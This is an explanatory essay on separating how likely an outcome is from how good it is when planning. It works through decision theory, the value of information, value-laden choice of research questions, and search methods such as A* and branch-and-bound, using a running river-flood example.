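# Separating the probability of an outcome from its desirability when planning about the future

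## What it means to separate how likely an outcome is from how good it is

In decision theory, the study of how to choose well when results are uncertain, the probability of an outcome and its desirability are separate quantities. A homeowner considering fire insurance estimates the chance of a fire, separately judges how bad a fire would be, and then combines the two numbers to decide. On this standard view, it is an understandable mistake to think a fire is more likely because it would be bad.

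One objection is that a planner with limited time cannot estimate probability and desirability separately, because nobody can forecast everything and choosing what to forecast requires some idea of what matters. This dispute belongs to epistemology (the theory of knowledge) as much as to decision theory, and it is partly about what "separate" means.

### Planners, outcomes and utilities

A *planner* is a person, group or machine that chooses actions by considering what they would lead to. In *Planning and decision theory*, Haddawy and Rendell (1990) described planning as formulating and choosing a sequence of actions that "will likely achieve a desirable outcome". This description includes both how likely an outcome is and how good it is.

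An *outcome* is a way things may turn out, described in as much detail as the decision needs. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) gives the example of a homeowner deciding whether to buy a $100 insurance policy on a $100,000 house. The homeowner controls the act (insure or do not) but not the state of the world (fire or no fire). Each pairing of an act with a state gives one outcome, so there are four, and the worst is no house and no payout.

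A *forecast* is a statement of how probable an outcome is, either outright or given that the planner takes a particular action. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the planner's own standards, and it need not be proportional to money. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to an even chance of three million, although the gamble pays 1.5 million on average. As crazy88 explained, their choice makes sense if gaining the first million matters more to them than going from one million to three. Suppose the utilities of nothing, one million and three million are 0, 1,000 and 1,500. The certain million then scores 1,000 and the gamble scores 0.5 × 1,500 = 750. These scores are *expected utilities*, calculated for each action by multiplying the probability of every outcome by its utility and adding the results. Statisticians often use a *loss function* instead, which measures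 how bad each action would be under each outcome, and look for the action with the smallest expected loss.

An outcome can be good "by the planner's own standards" even if those standards are dreadful. Expected utility is a way of fitting means to ends, and a planner can compute it whatever the ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants nuclear war above all else and knows which button will start it, and he would be perfectly coherent in pressing it.

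### Belief and desire as two inputs

In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume distinguished reason from passion, by which he meant every kind of desire and aversion. He argued that we use reason to learn what causes what, but that passion moves us to act. He also held that a passion cannot be true or false, because it is not a copy of anything and so has no original to match. A man's anger, he thought, no more refers to the world than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall. He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when its object does not exist or when the means they have chosen will not work, but in both cases he put the fault in the belief. For example, someone who wants a fruit for its taste stops wanting it on learning that it tastes bad.

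On the standard view of forecasting, wanting something is no evidence that it will happen. A farmer's wish for rain does not represent the weather, so it is no reason to forecast rain. Wishful thinkers infer what is from what ought to be. Hume's more famous warning was about the reverse inference. In the paragraph reprinted as *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, he complained that moral writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how.

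Two centuries after Hume, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey looked for a way to measure both belief and desire numerically from people's choices. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), he treated action as the joint product of how strongly people believe things and how much they want particular outcomes. He never worked out all the details, which he thought would have been like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley (2004) nonetheless argued in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* that parts of Ramsey's work surpass later decision theory.

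Economists and statisticians inherited their version of this separation from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage set out axioms that require a person's choices to be consistent, and proved a result that Binmore (2017) summarised in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Anyone who satisfies the axioms behaves as though maximising expected utility, with a probability for each relevant state of the world to represent belief and a utility for each relevant outcome to represent desire.

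Savage's theorem shows only that a consistent planner chooses as though working from two separate lists of numbers. The planner may not have drawn up the lists separately, or at all. The axioms also don't make the probabilities accurate. Binmore imagined a gambler, Alice, who feels lucky at roulette and bets accordingly. As long as her bets are consistent with each other, Savage's theory gives no reason to prefer anyone else's probabilities to hers, even though her feeling of luck may be the sort of hope that the standard view is supposed to keep out of such estimates.

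### A river, a town and a farm

In the example used throughout, a town and a farm stand on the same river, which has a 10% chance of flooding this season. Either can build protection that costs 4 and prevents all flood damage. Without it, a flood costs the town 50 and the farm 5.

| | Loss if the river floods (10%) | Loss if it does not (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town protects | 4 | 4 | 4 |
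| Town does not protect | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Farm protects | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Farm does not protect | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The town should protect because 4 is less than 5, and the farm should not because 0.5 is less than 4. They should make opposite decisions even though they agree completely about the river.

The general rule takes two lines. Let *p* be the probability of a flood, *C* the cost of protection and *L* the loss from an unprotected flood. Protecting costs *C* whatever happens, while not protecting costs *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which is *pL* on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper course when *C* < *pL*, and dividing both sides by *L* gives:

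**Protect if the probability exceeds cost divided by loss: *p* > *C*/*L*.**

The threshold is 4/50, or 8%, for the town and 4/5, or 80%, for the farm. Any forecast between those figures should lead them to different decisions. If the forecast dropped from 10% to 7%, the town should change its decision, but the farm's decision should be the same for any forecast from 0 to 79%.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traced it to work by Ångström in 1922. The published ratios he collected are mostly low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The town's 0.08 is within this range. The farm's 0.8 is unusual and was chosen to make the contrast clear. Richardson also pointed out that the model assumes people can put numbers on the consequences and care only about their average expense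 over the long run. Replacing money with utility relaxes both assumptions without changing the form of the calculation.

The standard view seems to work very well here. A forecaster who has never met the farmer or the mayor can publish "10%", and each of them can then decide what to do using their private knowledge of *C* and *L*.

A planner also needs to consider an outcome's *importance*, which is how much it matters to know about the outcome, as distinct from how good or bad it is. In the river example, we can measure importance by how much a perfect forecast would save. With such a forecast, the town would pay for protection only in seasons when the flood was coming, so its average expense would fall from 4 to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, a saving of 3.6. The farm's average expense would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, a saving of 0.1. Knowing about the flood is therefore thirty-six times as important to the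 town as to the farm, although an unprotected flood is only ten times as bad for the town. A flood too large for any protection to hold back would be a catastrophe for the town, but a perfect forecast of it would not help the town decide whether to pay for protection.

### The argument that forecasting cannot come first

The example hides a step. Somebody had already decided that the flood was the thing to forecast, and left out the price of wool, the mayor's health and the number of herons on the bank. Real planners do not start with that list in hand. The contrary argument begins from this point:

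1. There are far more outcomes than a planner has time to examine.
2. The planner must therefore choose which outcomes to examine and leave the rest alone.
3. A good choice of what to examine depends on what matters to the planner.
4. So the planner cannot finish forecasting before it has begun valuing.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. The essay *Why Planning is Hard* uses a deliberately easy case, a week with thirty free hours split into two-hour blocks and ten possible activities for each block. That makes 10<sup>15</sup> different weeks. Considering one per second would take about thirty-two million years, even without any uncertainty about how each week would go.

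Savage recognized the difficulty himself. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and built his theory for people who are able to follow the first. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, quotes his admission that planning even a picnic this way is utterly beyond our power. He therefore confined the theory to what he called a *small world*. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines this as a situation in which it is always feasible to look before leaping, whereas in a large world some decisions have to wait until they arise. Binmore stressed how much work Savage assumed a planner had done before the axioms apply. The planner has imagined every piece of information that might arrive, noted a gut reaction to each, and revised those reactions until they are all consistent. Such a planner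 doesn't have to choose what to examine, because they have already examined everything. The contrary argument concerns planners who haven't done all this work.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1 unless someone else does the choosing and supplies a list. Binmore, drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, made the same point about computing capacity, arguing that a planner in a large world has to decide how to use it and that there is currently no formal model of how to do so.

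The remaining premise, premise 3, is the most disputed. Hume gave it early support in the same section that separates reason from passion. He wrote that it "can never in the least concern us to know" which things are causes and which are effects if we are indifferent to both. The textbook method relies on something similar. In explaining how to set up a decision problem, crazy88 advised listing only the states of the world that affect the planner's preferences among acts, so a planner who follows this advice consults preferences before writing down any probabilities.

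Likelihood alone is a poor way to choose which outcomes to study. Binmore supposed that Alice would explore events she thinks likely more deeply than those at the edge of possibility, and a defender of the standard view might reply that this kind of filter needs no values. But in most seasons the river will not flood, so a town that studied the likeliest outcomes first would begin with the dry ones. It would also find endless near-certainties that concern nobody, such as which stones in the riverbed will be wet in March. Likelihood is a sensible part of a filter, but the other part has to be something like importance, which depends on values. For example, the 3.6 that a perfect forecast would save the town came from the town's own costs and losses.

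Separating an outcome's probability from its desirability concerns just the order of the work. A town may look into floods only because it fears them and still estimate the chance of one at 10%.

### Four questions in one

Whether a planner "can separate" probability from desirability is really four questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

In the river example, the truth of the forecast does not depend on anyone's values. A 10% forecast is accurate if, over many seasons with that forecast, the river floods in about one in ten, regardless of how much the town loses. People do choose what to call a flood, and they may set the mark at the height where water enters the houses because they care about houses. Once they have fixed the mark, how often the water reaches it is a factual question.

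The numbered argument is about whether anyone can forecast without consulting values. The answer may differ between parts of forecasting. A town council might decide that floods are worth forecasting, and a hydrologist might then produce the 10% figure from old gauge readings without knowing what the town stands to lose. Philosophers of science also dispute whether the hydrologist can stay so detached, citing inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

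Wanting an outcome can distort someone's estimate of its probability, which is an error, but it can also change the probability itself by moving people to act. A wish has no effect on rainfall, but a town that dreads wet streets may build a barrier that makes them less likely. Planners therefore have to predict their own actions, and their desires are evidence about what they will do. *Why Planning is Hard* counts one's own future motivation among the most important things to forecast, and mentions people who will not admit that they are never going to get up at six for the gym. Hume's point still holds for forecasts that assume a particular action. If the town builds nothing, its desire to stay dry does not affect how likely its streets are to get wet.

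An observer may be unable to tell a planner's beliefs from its values by watching a single choice. Suppose a stranger sees the town pay 4 for a flood barrier. The town may believe that the chance of a flood is 10% and that a flood would cost it 50, or that the chance is 50% and the cost would be 10. The expected loss is 5 either way, so the town builds the same barrier. The town might keep separate records of the probability and the cost, but the stranger can't infer either from this choice. Seeing more choices would help. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Savage's system makes it possible to elicit a person's prior probabilities from their preferences, assuming that a prize is worth the same to that person in every state of the world. State-dependent utility would violate that assumption.

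## Choosing which outcomes to forecast and which to evaluate

A town council can't forecast everything, so it has to rank questions before it has the answers. Decision theory offers a standard way to do this. More staff and faster computers would not remove the need to rank them, because every question can be split into more detailed ones, such as which street will flood, on which day, and how deeply.

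### What an answer is worth before anyone has it

The *value of information* is the improvement a planner can expect from learning something before choosing, such as the 3.6 that a perfect flood forecast would save the town or the 0.1 that it would save the farm. A short formula shows where the thirty-six-fold difference comes from. Without a forecast, a planner pays the smaller of *C*, the cost of protection, and *pL*, the average flood loss. With a perfect forecast, the planner pays *C* only in flood seasons, which averages *pC*. As long as protection costs less than an unprotected flood:

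**Value of a perfect forecast = min(*C*, *pL*) − *pC***

This value is greatest when *p* is exactly at the planner's threshold, *C*/*L*, and shrinks as *p* moves away in either direction. The town's threshold is 8% and the chance of a flood is 10%, so the town is close to undecided and gains nearly as much from a forecast as it could. The farm is far from its threshold of 80%, and even at that threshold a forecast would save it only 0.8.

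Probabilities alone can't produce such a ranking. Howard (1966) made this point in *Information Value Theory* against attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication to other problems. Shannon's theory measures the information in a message only by how improbable the message is. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of Shannon information. By that measure, a perfect flood forecast gives the town and the farm the same 0.47 bits per season.

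Howard's own example was a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company doesn't know what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. The cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. A bid of *b* wins with probability 1 − *b*/2 and earns *b* − 1/2 on average when it wins. Multiplying the two gives the expected profit, which peaks at 27/96 with a bid of 1.25. If a clairvoyant told the company its own costs, it could adjust its bid and expect 28/96, a gain of 1/96. If the clairvoyant revealed the lowest rival bid instead, the company could go just under it whenever that was worthwhile and expect 54/96, a gain of 27/96. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although its range is only twice as wide. Howard explained that the company can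 do more with the rival bid, because knowing it lets the company decide whether to win.

Learning both facts is worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 total from valuing each separately. So a planner can't always value questions one at a time and add up the results.

Howard used the value of clairvoyance as an upper limit on what any real study is worth. The town should not pay a hydrologist more than 3.6 for a flood forecast, however good, and the farm should not pay more than 0.1. Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, applied the same reasoning to the analysis behind a decision. Treating Howard's units as millions of dollars, he supposed that the company could learn its costs exactly by building a prototype for $20,000, buy a complete analysis for $3,000, or run a rougher simulation for $400 plus $350 per sample. The prototype would raise expected profit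 by only about $10,400, less than it cost. The best choice was a simulation with three samples, for a net gain of $820. A fourth sample would have been worth less than its $350 cost.

The town can't compute its 3.6 without a forecast, the 10%, and a valuation, the 50. It has to start with rough figures for both, use them to find which figures are worth improving, and then repeat the process. This is workable, but the method can rank only the questions that somebody has thought of. If nobody on the council remembers the old dam upstream, nobody will calculate the value of inspecting it.

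The thirty-six-fold ratio also assumes that both planners care only about average expense. For planners who dislike risk, analysts have measured the value of information either as the expected rise in utility or as the most the planner should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the rise in utility to compare different decisions when attitudes to risk matter. Comparing different planners is even harder because the unit of each planner's utility scale is arbitrary. A rise of 3.6 on the town's scale and 0.1 on the farm's would not show which of them needed the forecast more.

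### Values in the choice of subject

Howard's company knew that it wanted to make money, but people who study a society often have no particular decision to make. In *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), the German sociologist Weber asked how they choose what to study. He pointed out that even a single act of exchange has endlessly many features and causes, and that nothing in the features themselves shows which ones deserve attention.

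Weber argued that even a complete set of general laws would not let scientists work out which particular things to explain, so they could not choose their subjects by keeping whatever falls under a law and discarding the rest as accident. Buying and selling had the same general traits in antiquity as in his own day. Economists studied the modern money economy because mass exchange had become a basic part of their culture, and they could not have learned from any law of exchange that this mattered.

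This is Weber's idea of *value relevance*, which applies to things people disapprove of as well as things they approve of. He gave prostitution as an example of a culturally significant phenomenon, alongside religion and money. Significance in his sense is close to what a planner means by importance, so a town can consider floods important enough to study without wanting them to happen.

Weber held that values determine what researchers investigate and how deeply, and guide the concepts they build to do so. He denied that the findings therefore hold only for people with the same values. Scientific truth, he wrote, "is precisely what is valid for all who seek the truth". He gave the example of a Chinese reader who might reject a European author's ethical ideals outright but would still have to accept a correct proof. But he admitted that personal values had confused arguments even about simple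 causal connections, and he did not exempt the editors of his own journal. Hammersley (2017) reported that social scientists now widely reject Weber's ideal of value neutrality, but argued that it is mostly sound and that its critics have largely misunderstood it.

Philip Kitcher and Elizabeth Anderson have made related arguments about science in general. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher argued that science aims at significant truths rather than the complete truth about the world, and that what is significant depends on human interests, which change. He compared theories to maps. A mapmaker chooses what to show based on what users want to do, but the map can still place a station correctly or incorrectly. Kitcher counted curiosity among the relevant interests, which shows a limit of the value-of-information calculation. Knowing the number of herons on the bank has no value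 for the council's flood decision, but an ornithologist may reasonably spend a career studying it.

Anderson concluded in *Knowledge, Human Interests, and Objectivity in Feminist Epistemology* (1995) that if inquirers want significant truths, someone can fairly criticise an account for leaving out things that bear on the question, even if it contains no false statements. This conclusion is harder to fit into Weber's scheme.

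### Whether relevance requires something at stake

Kitcher and Anderson took for granted that there are people with interests. The cognitive scientists John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards went further and considered what it takes to find anything relevant at all. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012), they argued that a creature can't sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones by examining each in turn, because it doesn't have time to examine the irrelevant ones. They also doubted that relevant things share any features a theory could describe, just as no list of features makes every organism fit. They proposed studying how a system keeps adjusting what it attends to, for example by trading efficiency against resilience, and called this process *relevance realization*.

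In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and colleagues tied relevance realization to being alive. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so some things are good or bad for it before it has any explicit goals. On their account, an algorithm works in what Savage called a small world, where somebody else has already decided which variables exist. They concluded that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization.

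The claim that relevance has to come from somebody's concerns is much easier to defend than the claim that whoever judges relevance must have something at stake. A hydrologist on a fixed fee can use the town's and the farm's costs and losses, and none of her own, to work out that a flood forecast matters more to the town. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the town had to supply those figures and the list of options, so a living agent had already done the essential work. But then the requirement is only that somebody has a stake, and the person or machine judging relevance can use that stake without having one. Being alive also explains little about which questions people ask, since the townspeople and the farmer are equally alive and the difference between 3.6 and 0.1 comes entirely from *C* and *L*.

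The argument about algorithms also has a gap. A program that searches only a fixed list of variables will never notice the dam, but that doesn't show that no program could revise its list. Language models have no metabolism, yet they can often pick out the relevant passages of a long document in response to a vague request. They may have learned this skill from text written by living people, as a defender of the argument might say, but that wouldn't show that they lack it.

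### Forecasts also decide what is worth evaluating

Forecasts also affect which outcomes planners need to evaluate, because planners often don't know how good an outcome would be until they have thought about it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, used an economic model of this to study how decisions change as machines make prediction cheaper. They called the work of finding out the payoffs *judgement*. In their example, a bank that is certain a card payment is fraudulent will refuse it. A bank that is unsure also has to put effort into working out how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer and how bad to let a fraud through.

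The model has two possible states of the world. A safe action has a known payoff, and a risky action has either a high or a low payoff in each state. The planner can learn the risky action's payoff in a state by thinking about that state, but each period of thought succeeds only with some probability, and delay reduces the planner's overall payoff.

For example, suppose the town can hold its spring fair in the hall, which is worth 6, or on the river meadow, which is worth 10 if people enjoy it there and 0 if they don't. The river will be high or low with equal probability. High water might be a fine backdrop or a nuisance, and so might low water. Until the council has thought it through, it gives each an independent 50% chance of being enjoyable. Leaving aside the cost of thinking, the expected values are:

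| What the council finds out before choosing | Expected value of the fair |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| Whether the river will be high or low | 6 |
| What people would enjoy at each level | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

The forecast has no value by itself because, whichever level it predicts, the meadow is still an even bet worth 5, so the council books the hall. Judgement by itself helps a little, because there is a one-in-four chance of discovering that people would enjoy the meadow at either level. Once the council has made that judgement, a forecast adds 1 to the expected value. Prediction and judgement are then *complements*, meaning each makes the other more valuable.

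A strong hunch can reverse this. If the council is already sure that people would enjoy the meadow at low water, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that they would enjoy it at high water, a forecast is worth 2 before any further thinking and 1.6 after it. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' general result that prediction and judgement are complements unless the planner expects very different payoffs in the two states before thinking about them, in which case they are substitutes. Agrawal and colleagues marked their draft as very preliminary, and they assumed, without trying to show it, that only people can exercise judgement.

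A forecast can also reduce the number of outcomes a planner needs to evaluate. A council that knows the river will be low does not need to decide how desirable high water would be. According to the argument against separation, a planner has to start evaluating outcomes before it can finish forecasting. Planners who have to work out what they want also need to start forecasting before they can finish evaluating.

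### From choosing the question to shaping the answer

The blogger apxhard, in *Large Language Models are Evidence Against the Fact Value Distinction*, pointed out that people have to choose which questions to ask and which observations to write down, and concluded from this that facts come from values.

An individual forecast does not depend on a person's values just because those values led the person to request it. Suppose a town and a farm each hire a hydrologist to estimate the chance that a river will pass the same mark this season. Neither calculation includes the client's reason for asking, and if the estimates differ, the hydrologists will compare gauge records and methods, not their clients' budgets. The town may pay for a longer study and get a more precise figure, but both studies estimate the same probability. Importance may affect how heavily a forecast counts when someone grades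 the forecaster, and values may influence whether a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis, but neither effect follows from the choice of question.

Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, quote the philosopher Ward's view that values filter the research process and so make later decisions value-laden. This is more plausible for a whole body of research than for one estimate, because a set of true answers can mislead by what it omits. For example, a consultant might truthfully tell the council that the river stays within its banks nine years in ten and that an unprotected flood causes a loss of 50, but leave out a 0.5% chance each season that the old dam will fail, causing a loss of 2,000. The expected loss from the dam is 10, twice the expected loss from ordinary floods. Leaving an outcome out of an expected-utility calculation is equivalent to setting its probability to zero, so if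 the council treats the report as complete, the omission has the same effect as a false forecast.

In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004), Anderson discussed a real case from research on divorce. Researchers who think of divorce as an injury tend to ask what damage it did. Even if all their findings are correct, a reader may not learn whether anyone ended up better off. Anderson preferred the approach of Abigail Stewart and her colleagues, who saw divorce as a change that could bring both gains and losses, and asked about both. She accepted that values had guided their questions too, but she required that the research could still produce findings unwelcome to people with those values. As Ratti and Russo note, she thought that such findings could also give people reason to revise their values. Ratti and Russo also mention mainstream economics, which for a long time did not count housewives'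 work as proper labour. Figures for paid work could have been accurate and still have given a poor picture of how much work people did.

Authors can state their rule for which outcomes to include in a forecast, even though they can't list everything they left out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has had to choose such a rule for sea level. Its 2007 report projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century across its emissions scenarios. The report explained that this range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow because scientists did not understand them well enough to quantify them. An engineer who used only this range would have missed the possibility that mattered most to a low-lying city.

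In its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), the IPCC gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, though it had low confidence in that figure. The IPCC calls such cases *low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes* and explains that it considers them because their consequences could be so large. It did not treat the severity of a two-metre rise as a reason to think it more probable, and left the likely range unchanged.

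The IPCC did not give the two-metre sea-level rise a probability, so a city can't calculate the expected loss from it without first estimating one, and some readers may mistake a vivid outcome for a probable one. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall is still better off with the warning, because leaving the two-metre rise out of an expected-loss calculation amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

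## Searching for outcomes that can be reached

A town council may care more about ending floods for good than about anything else, but if nothing the town could afford would end them, the council should spend its time on other goals. It is looking for the best *attainable outcomes*, which are outcomes that some available course of action has a real chance of reaching. To find them, it has to search through possible plans, and there are usually far too many to check them all.

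Suppose the council makes one decision about the river every year for ten years. Each time it can raise the barrier, dredge the channel, clear the drains, buy out the lowest houses or save its money. These five options give 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 possible plans. At one second per plan, considering them all would take 113 days without a break. Adding an eleventh year would raise this to 565 days.

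This count treats each plan as a fixed list. If the council wants a plan that responds to floods, it needs one decision for the first year, two for the second (one in case the first year brought a flood and one in case it didn't), four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth. That makes 1,023 decisions and about 10<sup>715</sup> possible plans. A computer that checked a billion plans per second would still need about 10<sup>706</sup> seconds.

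A planner can save work by examining promising plans first and by ruling out whole groups of plans without examining them. Both require some idea of what the planner wants.

### Examining promising plans first

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard method in computer science for searching in a useful order. Geffner's *Selecting Actions and Making Decisions* compares it with Dijkstra's algorithm, which searches outwards from the starting point, nearest places first. Someone using Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest route from Los Angeles to New York would also find the shortest route to Mexico City along the way. A* avoids this by also estimating how far each place is from the destination.

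For example, suppose a van has to take sandbags from a depot to a hospital 9 km due east. One road from the depot runs 4 km east to a mill, and another runs 2 km west to a quarry. The driver knows the straight-line distances between places but has to look up the roads. Using A*, the driver would proceed as follows:

1. Score each place the van can reach next by adding the distance driven to the straight-line distance left. The mill scores 4 + 5 = 9, and the quarry scores 2 + 11 = 13.
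2. Look up the roads from the place with the lowest score. A winding 6 km road leads from the mill to the hospital, so the hospital scores 4 + 6 + 0 = 10.
3. Stop when the destination itself has the lowest score. Any route through the quarry must be at least 13 km long, so the 10 km route is the shortest.

With Dijkstra's algorithm, the driver would have started with the quarry because it is nearer, then looked up the roads beyond it, up to 10 km from the depot.

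A* is certain to find the shortest route only if its estimates of the remaining distance are never too high. Suppose the driver wrongly believed that the hospital was at least 12 km from the mill. The mill would then score 16, and if there was a 15 km route through the quarry, the driver would take it and never find the 10 km one. Estimates that are too low are safe, because the driver uses them only to decide where to look. The straight-line distance from the mill, 5 km, would be a poor forecast of the road's length, 6 km, but it is a good guide for the search.

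According to Geffner, planning programs can produce such estimates automatically by solving an easier version of the problem, for example one in which no action undoes the effects of earlier ones. Good estimates can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a program has to examine. A Rubik's Cube has more than 10<sup>20</sup> configurations, and when Geffner wrote, computers could explore about 10<sup>10</sup>. Programs with good estimates had nevertheless found the shortest solutions from arbitrary starting positions by examining less than one configuration in ten billion.

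The driver's goal affects this search only through the estimates of the remaining distance. If a farm beyond the quarry needed the sandbags instead, the driver would recalculate those estimates and might well try the quarry first, but the lengths of the roads would not change.

### Ruling out plans without examining them

Another standard method, *branch-and-bound*, lets a planner discard many plans at once:

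1. Find one complete plan and work out how good it is.
2. Divide the other plans into branches, such as those that begin with dredging and those that begin with clearing the drains.
3. For each branch, set an upper limit on how good any plan in it could be.
4. Drop every branch whose limit is no higher than the value of the plan in hand. Divide the remaining branches into smaller ones and repeat, replacing the plan in hand whenever a better one turns up.

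If the council can drop one of its five options for the first year, it removes 1,953,125 plans and saves almost 23 days. Dropping an option for the tenth year, once the other nine decisions are fixed, removes only one plan and saves one second. Early cuts save the most work but are the hardest to justify, because so much could still happen afterwards.

When results are uncertain, the upper limit has to combine probability and value. Suppose the council has a plan with an expected utility of 5 and is considering a branch whose only possible benefit is a large government grant. If no plan in the branch gives more than a 2% chance of the grant, and the grant is worth at most 100, then no plan in the branch can have an expected utility above 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the council can drop the whole branch. If the grant could be worth as much as 1,000, the limit rises to 20 and the council has to keep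 searching the branch.

| Highest possible chance of the prize | Highest possible value of the prize | Upper limit for the branch | With a plan worth 5 in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | Drop |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Keep |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | Keep |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | Drop |

Whether a branch is worth exploring depends on both its probability and the size of the prize. A 2% chance is small enough to ignore when the prize is worth at most 100, because the branch is then worth at most 2. If the prize could be worth 1,000, the branch could be worth 20, and a planner who ignored everything less likely than 5% would miss it. A planner who simply chased the largest prizes would spend time on a 0.1% chance of 1,000, which is worth at most 1.

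Values also determine how precise a forecast needs to be. A branch is worth examining if the chance of winning the prize is greater than the value of the current plan divided by the largest possible prize. This threshold is 5/100 = 5% for the smaller prize and 5/1,000 = 0.5% for the larger one. For the smaller prize, the council needs to know only that the chance is below 5%, not whether it is 2% or 0.02%. Knowing that the chance is at most 2% isn't enough for the larger prize, because it could still be above or below 0.5%.

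These cuts are safe only if the true figures cannot exceed the limits. If 2% is just somebody's impression and the true chance of the smaller prize is 10%, the council will have dropped a branch worth 10 in favour of a plan worth 5.

### Why there may be no best plan to find

Branch-and-bound finds the best plan in a definite set of plans. The philosopher John Pollock argued that, outside simple artificial problems, planners can't search for the best plan at all, partly because there are too many situations to plan for. In *Against Optimality*, he imagined a planner who could take account of only 300 yes-or-no facts about the world. A plan covering every situation would need instructions for 2<sup>300</sup> of them, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, which is a trillion times his figure for the number of elementary particles in the universe.

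Size alone doesn't make a problem hard, as another of Pollock's examples shows. There are 300 numbered blocks on a table and a button for each one. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the matching block. Removing a block earns $100. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a dry block but has only a 10% chance of removing a greasy one. The player has 300 chances to press a button and can pay $1 to look at the table between one chance and the next.

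Pollock calculated that the player could end up in more than 10<sup>744</sup> different states of knowledge, and he reported that none of the planning programs he had surveyed could solve the problem. Everyone he asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. Pressing a button for the first time is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53 on average. A block that is still there after one attempt must be greasy, so trying it again is worth only 0.1 × 100 − 2 = $8. There are as many blocks as presses, so every repeat would use up a press worth $53 on another block. This reasoning works like a bound, and it requires both the probabilities and the payoffs.

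Most problems are less regular than this, so people and robots make small plans for particular purposes. Pollock argued that among these *local plans* there is usually no best one. He described an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to the first office is worth 10, delivering it to the second is worth 8, and recharging the robot's battery is worth 5. Delivering to the first office seems best, but delivering to the second and then recharging is worth 13. Delivering to the first and then recharging is worth 15, but adding another useful errand to the second delivery could be worth more. Since a planner can always extend the worse plan, no plan is better than all the alternatives.

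Pollock argued that a rule against combining unrelated plans would exclude some correct answers, even though it would keep the battery out of the robot's comparison. He gave the example of a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once might damage the springs but would be better than carrying only one. If there is time, it is best to make two trips, which combines two separate plans.

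Pollock proposed that planners should instead evaluate changes to a *master plan*, which consists of everything they have decided to do and not yet done. A change is worth making if it raises the expected utility of the master plan:

**Value of a change = expected utility with the change − expected utility without it**

Switching from the first office to the second would lower the value of the robot's master plan by 2, whatever the robot has decided about the battery. It can therefore compare the two offices without having to decide which plan is best overall. It also never finishes planning. It adopts improvements as it finds them and, when it has to act, uses the best plan it has found so far.

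Pollock's proposal still compares plans by expected utility, but it makes the choice of which changes to consider much more important. Trying changes at random would take far too long. In Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition*, a planner first uses its values to choose goals, which are partial descriptions of how it would like the world to be, and looks for ways to achieve them. It then uses its values again to judge each resulting plan by all its effects. For example, someone who wants vanilla ice cream might find a friend who will give them some only if they eat a dill pickle first. This plan achieves the goal, but the ice cream is much less enjoyable after a pickle.

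Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, described goals as a useful approximation to a planner's full preferences. A hungry monkey may have the goal of getting bananas, but it also cares how many it gets, how long that takes, and whether it slips on a peel. The goal helps the monkey focus its search on plans that get bananas, and its full preferences help it choose among them.

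Probabilities also help in deciding which goals to plan for. A person walking through tiger country doesn't need to escape from a tiger until one appears, but by then it would be too late to fetch a gun. Pollock suggested multiplying the value of escaping if a tiger appeared by the chance that one will appear, and planning for the escape if the result is large enough. He thought probabilities and utilities would plausibly help a great deal in directing a search, but he had not built a program to test this.

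### How people narrow the search

People can't examine every plan either, and psychologists have studied which ones they leave out. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested 46 volunteers in London on a game with six boxes. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. Players had between two and eight moves to finish with as much as they could, and eight moves allowed 256 sequences.

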